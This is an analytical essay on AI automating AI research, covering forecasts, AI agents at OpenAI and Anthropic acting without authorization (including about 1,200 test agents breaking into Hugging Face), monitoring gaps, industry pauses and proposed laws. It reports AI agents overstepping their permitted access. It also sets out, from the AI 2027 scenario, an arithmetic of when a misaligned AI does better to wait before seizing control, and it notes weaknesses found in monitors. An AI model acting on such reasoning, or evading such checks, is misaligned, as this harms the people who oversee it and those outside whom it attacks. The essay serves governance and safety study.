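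Twenty of the 25 researchers called the automation of AI research one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reports that all but two thought it could lead to an intelligence explosion. The paper itself makes a weaker claim, that only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could achieve recursive self-improvement. It also reports that 16 of the interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. So most of the researchers seem to have thought an explosion was possible, though not necessarily likely.

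Seventeen interviewees described a gradual path, in which AI first helps with programming and then becomes more independent. Field and colleagues divide it into three stages: AI speeds up researchers, then handles parts of projects while people still set the overall direction, then runs whole research cycles. Companies might impose the last stage on their staff. One professor predicted that "the human will become the bottleneck, the companies will try to remove the humans". A researcher at a leading company expected human time to stop limiting progress once models can evaluate their own answers.

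The researchers disagreed about how soon this would happen and how hard it would be. Those at leading companies mostly saw a clear path, while academics more often saw major obstacles, such as AI's difficulty in recognising a groundbreaking idea. Those at companies said they had watched sceptical arguments fail year after year. But they acknowledged that believers are more likely to join these companies, and some of the more sceptical researchers pointed out that companies have a financial reason to exaggerate. The researchers were also split over whether governments should set fixed limits that trigger a response, though almost all favoured more transparency.

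Transparency matters more if the most capable systems stay inside the companies, because outsiders might then see no sign that people were leaving the loop until long afterwards. Of the 20 interviewees who gave a clear view on release, half expected companies to keep such systems to themselves and a fifth expected companies to release them.

These figures are weak evidence of what AI researchers in general think. The sample wasn't random, and ten of the 25 participants came through personal contacts or recommendations. The 20 who saw a severe and urgent risk are only 11 percent of those invited, and people who worry about a subject are probably more willing to talk about it. The interviewer asked about *AI 2027* early on and described it to anyone who hadn't read it, which may have shaped later answers. Two of the three researchers behind the study, Douglas and David Krueger, had co-written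 *Gradual Disempowerment*. The interviewer didn't ask directly how human review would fade, so the interviews are better evidence of what researchers fear than of the order in which people would lose their roles.

### The November 2026 forecasts

On November 10, 2026, the *AI 2027* group moved its forecasts much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "Superhuman AI Researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slow development. Previously, even Daniel Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, gave only a 50 percent chance of it arriving before 2029. The group also gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

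Their milestone is roughly the point at which a company would choose AI researchers alone over the world's best human researchers without AI. A company can reach it while still employing human researchers. Suppose AI alone produces ten units of research, people alone produce one, and the two together produce twelve. The company has passed the milestone, but it would still lose a sixth of its output by dismissing its human researchers.

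The main reason for the change was METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, so the forecast shares that estimate's weaknesses. If METR is right, AI is speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*.

The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. When *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, the group considered 2027 the most likely single year for human-level AI. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) then put full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had. The project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's estimate for that milestone earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Revising a forecast when the evidence changes is sensible, but four positions in 19 months suggest that plans should not depend on a single date.

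Others are somewhat less alarmed. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50 percent. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), even people who worry about extreme risks mostly think those risks are a few years away.

Such forecasts are also easy to misread. Lifland worries that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. In reply to remarks like this, roon of OpenAI pointed out that some people mean extinction and others mean gradual disempowerment. thezvi separates the time when AI has taken over AI research from the point of no return. The group's milestone is closer to AI taking over AI research, and people might or might not still have their veto when it is reached.

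### Whether people would notice, and whether AI would wait

One objection to all the gradual scenarios is that people would notice and react. Some of the interviewed researchers expected governments to step in if companies kept powerful systems to themselves, and one thought the FBI would raid those companies. People who see their colleagues lose influence might also defend their own influence more carefully.

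*AI 2027* answers this by having people notice. The safety team finds the evidence, somebody leaks it, Congress issues subpoenas and foreign leaders demand a pause. The committee still votes to continue, because stopping has an obvious downside and the danger is uncertain. But the result would have changed if two members had voted differently, so the story doesn't prove that public reaction is useless. It suggests that people need to decide in advance what evidence would make them stop, since any evidence found during a race will look inconclusive to someone.

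The reply works less well for the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment*, because there may be no incident to leak. People could see every change and still disagree about whether humans had lost influence. A researcher who now approves 50 AI projects a week may feel more influential than one who used to run a single project by hand.

The other objection is that a capable AI with bad aims wouldn't wait for people to give up their roles one by one. In *AI 2027*, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt a coup, but it holds off because people might still manage to switch it off, and waiting is safer while they keep giving it more power. Whether an AI does better to wait depends on the risks of waiting. Suppose it has a 70 percent chance of success now and would have a 95 percent chance in three months. If there is a 10 percent chance that people catch or replace it before then, waiting gives it about an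 86 percent chance overall, which is better than acting now. If that risk is 40 percent, waiting gives it only a 57 percent chance, so it does better to act at once.

A model that its developers will replace in six weeks has little time to build influence gradually, but it has more reason to act early or to pass its aims to its successor. Agent-4 can be patient because OpenBrain lets it design Agent-5. A laboratory could remove that option by having people, or a different AI system that it has more reason to trust, design each successor.

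## Incidents, commitments and laws: whether people can still stop the process

People stopped parts of AI development several times in the summer of 2026. In June the US government forced Anthropic to withdraw two models. OpenAI and Anthropic later paused some of their own training because their agents had acted without permission on other organisations' computers. So people can still stop some AI development. But the companies paused only after the damage was done, and OpenAI did so almost eight weeks after one of its teams had seen the first signs of trouble.

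### Who noticed, and how late

In July, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills when some of its agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Chan and colleagues put the number of agents at about 1,200, each of which was supposed to work alone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
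| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| July 5 | Security staff respond to an outage that agents caused, and testing later resumes |
| July 11 | Agents get into Hugging Face's systems |
| July 16 | Hugging Face publicly discloses the intrusion |
| July 19 | An alert at OpenAI prompts an investigation, and staff begin to stop the tests |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion |

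Hugging Face disclosed the attack three days before OpenAI's alert, so the victim noticed it before the company whose agents were responsible. The warning from late May could have prevented the attack, but the leaders who handled the July outage didn't realise how serious the agents' earlier behaviour had been.

In the growth models, a laboratory removes a fault as soon as a reviewer catches it. Suppose instead that reviewers catch half of all faults at each review, but only half of their warnings lead to action. Each review then removes only 25 percent of faults, and each fault affects at least twice as many generations. In this example, getting every warning to someone who can stop the work would help as much as doubling the share of faults that reviewers catch.

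OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it didn't run them on these tests. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents reached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI had improved the system using what it learned from this incident, so the claim is weak evidence of how well the monitors would catch something new. An employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks trying to defeat OpenAI's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses.

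### Stopping by default

OpenAI has since changed what happens after an alert. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the company aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its monitors detecting worrying activity. For the most serious alerts, it expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false.

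OpenAI's rule is an improvement because unclear evidence now leads to a stop, and the people who want to continue would have to show that it is safe. In *AI 2027*, by contrast, the committee keeps using a suspect model because the evidence against it is inconclusive. But OpenAI's rule applies only to activity that triggers a serious alert, and a model with subtly wrong aims might never trigger one.

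In an hour, 1,200 agents do 1,200 hours of work, about as much as one person does in 30 weeks. OpenAI therefore wants severe problems to trigger an automatic shutdown. People would no longer decide every shutdown, but they would keep an effective veto if restarting required human approval. A mistaken shutdown would then waste time without letting a dangerous system continue.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 percent to the inference compute (the computing power used to run models) that it monitors. With a fixed supply of chips, the models would do about a sixth less work. That would add at most about a day and a half to a generation that takes one week, far less than a four-week human review. A manager choosing between them will find it hard to justify the longer delay unless human review catches faults that the monitors miss.

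### What the companies halted

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped running its most advanced models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. When it published its account on August 26, its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff tested the safeguards and gathered evidence about the models' behaviour.

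Anthropic also stopped some work. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company disclosed three incidents in July, all in cybersecurity tests. The UK's AI Security Institute reported another, from a test where the institute had deliberately given Claude internet access. Anthropic suspended outside security tests of unreleased models, briefly suspended its own, and paused the riskier kinds of reinforcement learning for several weeks. By September it had resumed most of this training, but some parts were still on hold pending manual review or better monitoring.

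Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and each reassigned team had to meet set security criteria before returning to its old job. A condition like this is better than a fixed end date because work resumes only when someone has shown that the problem is fixed, whereas a two-week pause can end with the problem still there.

These expensive pauses are good evidence that leading companies can stop work when they are frightened or embarrassed enough, but weaker evidence that a routine review would stop a model that had done no visible harm. Both companies paused only parts of their work, and in September OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, one of the models whose development it had slowed.

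### A stop from outside

On June 12, the US Department of Commerce used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which Anthropic restored on July 1. According to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026), an executive order in June had called only for a voluntary framework, in which companies would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. Lawfare calls the result a licensing system in practice.

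The withdrawal shows that a government can act within days, without a new law, even against a leading company. But taking a model away from customers doesn't by itself stop the developer from using it to build a successor. To interrupt AI's work on AI, a government would have to restrict what the company does inside its own data centres, which is harder to observe.

### Why a lone pause mostly changes who leads

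Suppose two laboratories are equally advanced, their machines need six weeks to produce each generation, and a review that pauses the work takes another four. If both laboratories review every generation, each generation takes them ten weeks. If only one does, it completes three generations in 30 weeks while its rival completes five. Each laboratory goes faster by skipping review whatever the other does, so both may skip it even if they would prefer that neither did.

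Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applies the term to the laboratories. A laboratory can gain an advantage just by reviewing less often. Reviewing every fourth generation cuts the average time per generation from ten weeks to seven, and reviewing every sixteenth cuts it to just over six. Competition can therefore push a company along path C, where the number of generations between human reviews doubles each time, without anyone proposing to end review.

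A pause by one company has a similar problem. Suppose the leader is two months ahead and stops for six months while a rival continues at the same speed. The rival catches up after two months and is four months ahead by the end. The world's most advanced AI is then only two months behind where it would have been without the pause. Unless others slow down too, a company's pause can't delay the most advanced AI by more than the lead that company had.

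In June, Anthropic explained why it would not promise to pause alone. It expects that it would slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier did the same in a way it could verify. Everyone would also have to agree on what starts a pause, what ends it and who settles disputes. OpenAI instead argued that month that democratic governments, not any one company, should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

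Both positions are defensible, but a company holding either one can keep going while it waits for somebody else. Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician who writes about algorithms and society, said in Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced* that he didn't consider Anthropic's statement a genuine call to slow down.

The argument against a lone pause is also weaker for some dangers. If a company's own agents are attacking outsiders, the company can end that danger by stopping them, whatever its rivals do. The August pauses were of this kind. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace until companies agree on shared safety standards. He believes no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly "at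 maximum speed for much longer".

Verification would make a joint pause easier to trust, but it is difficult. Anthropic points out that training runs are much easier to hide than missile silos and use equipment with many other uses. A company that secretly continued could take the lead from those that paused. Countries have developed ways to verify compliance with arms treaties, such as the one on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but doing so took decades.

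In July, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies asked the US to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (The Next Web, *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*). According to Fortune (2026), the signatories included Pachocki and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. They asked for the means to slow down if it became necessary, not for an immediate slowdown.

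### From a call to slow down to a fourteen-day wait

Amodei went further in September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI's help with building AI had drastically sped up progress and because the Hugging Face incident could have been catastrophic with more capable agents. He proposed independent evaluators inside companies, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordination with authoritarian governments. Models would still improve, but slowly enough for companies to make them safe.

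OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and Elon Musk both backed the call, but they may have meant different things by it. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports Musk's view that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing by when developers create AI above a given capability level. Under that definition, withholding a finished model doesn't count as slowing down, and the model can still help build the next one.

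Amodei's essay *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed a law that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic now waits 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve the next one, and that Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Anthropic also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks.

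A company could leave a model unused for two weeks without anyone examining it, so a required wait doesn't guarantee a review. But if the company has to wait 14 days anyway, a two-week review adds nothing to the generation time, and a 60-day wait leaves room for a four-week review with a month to spare. The wait would therefore remove the main commercial reason for following path C.

How much a wait slows research depends on how much the research relies on the newest model. Anthropic recently finished new models about six weeks apart. If each wait delayed the next model by its full length, a generation would take eight weeks under the voluntary rule and about 15 to 19 weeks under Amodei's proposed law. The real delay would be shorter, because the previous model could continue the research during the wait. As Parekh describes it, the rule applies to new frontier models, so a company might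 still make many changes to a model's scaffold while it waits.

Amodei still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that Amodei doesn't explain why he thinks Anthropic would recognise this in time. Anyone who holds a veto could also recognise the danger too late, and specifying in advance what evidence would trigger the veto would partly address this problem.

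### Thresholds and evaluators

Some AI companies have tried to specify that evidence by setting thresholds. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy requires extra safeguards once models reach certain levels of capability or risk, so checks depend on capability gains instead of dates. OpenAI applied a threshold in August when it determined that Astra might have critical hacking abilities. It required more monitoring and kept many Astra projects paused until they met stricter security standards.

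Thresholds for automated research are harder to apply. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework set one of its critical thresholds at a generation of improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 (about four weeks), with that pace sustained for several months. By the time anyone could confirm that, the company would have completed at least three generations. Models should reach Anthropic's early warning threshold sooner, but METR thought Anthropic's July models might already have crossed it. A threshold triggers a review only if the company can tell that a model has reached it, and the company has a reason to decide that the model hasn't.

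Independent evaluators could reduce that conflict of interest. Anthropic has begun working with evaluators inside the company, who are meant to have access like an employee's, and Altman promised the same at OpenAI. But thezvi says neither company is giving evaluators all the access it promised, partly to protect trade secrets, and doubts that audits will be effective unless there are consequences for failing them.

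Some employees have chosen to leave. Singh (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO Amodei sounds alarm, urges slowdown in AI development* that the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic days before Amodei's September essay, warning of a race to self-improving superintelligence. Joe Benton, a safety researcher, had left two weeks earlier to evaluate AI from outside. Their departures drew attention to the problem, but Anthropic also lost two people who might have objected from within.

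### Which kinds of rule would stop path C

A rule can require a review of every generation, after a set time, or after a set gain in capability. Reviewing every generation turns path C into path A, as long as the company can't avoid review by calling a new system an update. Reviews every three months also keep the time between reviews from growing, but more generations fit into each three-month period as the machines speed up.

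If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, a review each time capability doubles would happen about every seven or eight generations, however quickly they arrived. Reviewing at each doubling addresses path C most directly, because it limits how unfamiliar the next system can be to the reviewers. But it depends on a trustworthy measure of capability.

By contrast, a speed limit alone would give reviewers more time to prepare, but it would not reduce how much capability grows between reviews. Suppose a law allows capability to double at most once every three months. On path C, an interval of 32 generations would then take at least 13 months instead of 32 weeks, but the system reviewed at the end would still be 21 times as capable as the last one reviewed. If the law also required a review every three months, each system reviewed would be at most twice as capable as the previous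 one.

### Laws that exist and laws that might

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems, such as some used in hiring or medicine, so that people can monitor them, disregard their output and stop them. This helps people oversee AI in use, but it doesn't require anyone to approve a new generation of AI before it builds the next.

Since August 2026, the European Commission has also had the power to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict access to the EU market and fine providers. It can use those powers without waiting for a fixed date, but it is unclear how far they extend into a laboratory. The Next Web reported in October that some lawyers argue the Act's research exemption covers the tests in which OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents attacked outsiders. The exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, so the Commission might reply that it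 stopped applying once the agents reached real companies. On December 4, Reuters cited a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month.

The dispute matters because most of path C could happen before any model reaches the market. Chan and colleagues find that current mandatory reporting rules either don't adequately cover companies' internal use of AI for research or don't specify what to report.

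According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Department of Commerce, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies and let the government limit how fast capabilities grow.

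Andy Burnham proposed an international agreement, the "Manchester Compact", in a November statement from the Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI*. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The UK plans to pursue it through its G20 presidency in 2027.

| Rule | What its checks depend on | Effect on path C |
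|---|---|---|
| EU human-oversight duty | Use of a high-risk system | None while a model stays in the laboratory |
| EU powers over general-purpose models | The Commission's decision | Could interrupt it, but sets no interval |
| FRONTIER Act | The regulator's decision | Could interrupt it, but sets no interval |
| MONITOR Act | Each release | Unreleased generations could go unreviewed |
| SAFE AI Act | Capability gain per period, with evaluators on site | Slows it, and evaluators might notice longer intervals |
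| Manchester Compact | Not yet settled | None yet |
| Anthropic's 14-day wait | Each new frontier model | Slows it and makes review cheaper |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to requiring a review of every generation of models, but it covers only models that a company releases. Between July and October, Anthropic finished training three models that it had not released. A company could use unreleased models to build several successors and ask for approval of only the last.

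The SAFE AI Act is the strongest of the three on path C because it combines a growth limit with people inside the companies. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, long enough for 13 generations at Anthropic's recent pace. If Congress passed it in January 2027, the limits might begin in mid-2028. The *AI 2027* group expects AI to outperform the best human researchers before then.

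### Delay and the abuse of a power to stop

Chan and colleagues propose that governments consider limiting how much capabilities can increase in a given period. They also suggest that independent assessors evaluate AI systems before companies use them internally, or work inside companies as the US nuclear regulator's resident inspectors do at power plants. Assessment before internal use would address path C at the right point, as long as work had to wait for the result. Their other suggestions include tools to verify agreements, closer oversight of data centres that run automated research, and ways to pause specific AI research workloads.

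They name two costs. The first is delay. In their example of full automation, nine doublings of software efficiency take about 17 months. If a law allowed at most one doubling every three months, the same progress would take about 29 months. The public would get any resulting medicines about a year later, a serious loss for people who were ill in the meantime.

But the limit would have no effect for the first eight months, because progress would still be slower than the law allowed. If AI development never accelerated that much, the limit would have almost no downside. Once it did take effect, people would have three months to understand each doubling instead of as little as two weeks. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies used it to make AI safer. The limit in this example would provide about one year, which seems worth the delay if companies use it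 for that.

The second drawback is that someone could abuse the power to stop. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed rule could let a government slow research at every company except a favoured one. The June withdrawal, whatever the reasons for it, makes this easy to imagine because one department acted against one company. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. If outsiders can't read the rules, they can't easily tell a safety decision from favouritism.

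A published growth limit that applied to every company above the same threshold would be harder to abuse than a power to withdraw individual models. The government could still favour a company when it measured capability or granted exceptions, so companies would need a quick way to appeal. Emergency stops could also expire after a few weeks unless a court or an independent panel renewed them. But work could then restart before anyone had shown that it was safe, so the panel would need enough technical staff to judge its safety before the stop expired.

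International agreement looks even harder. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump rejected Amodei's September call, saying "whoever wins AI wins", while China's state-run Global Times described it as an attempt to hold China back. According to Amodei, the two governments have agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Either country could use it to warn the other of an attack like the one on Hugging Face, but not to check whether the other's laboratories were still reviewing what they built.
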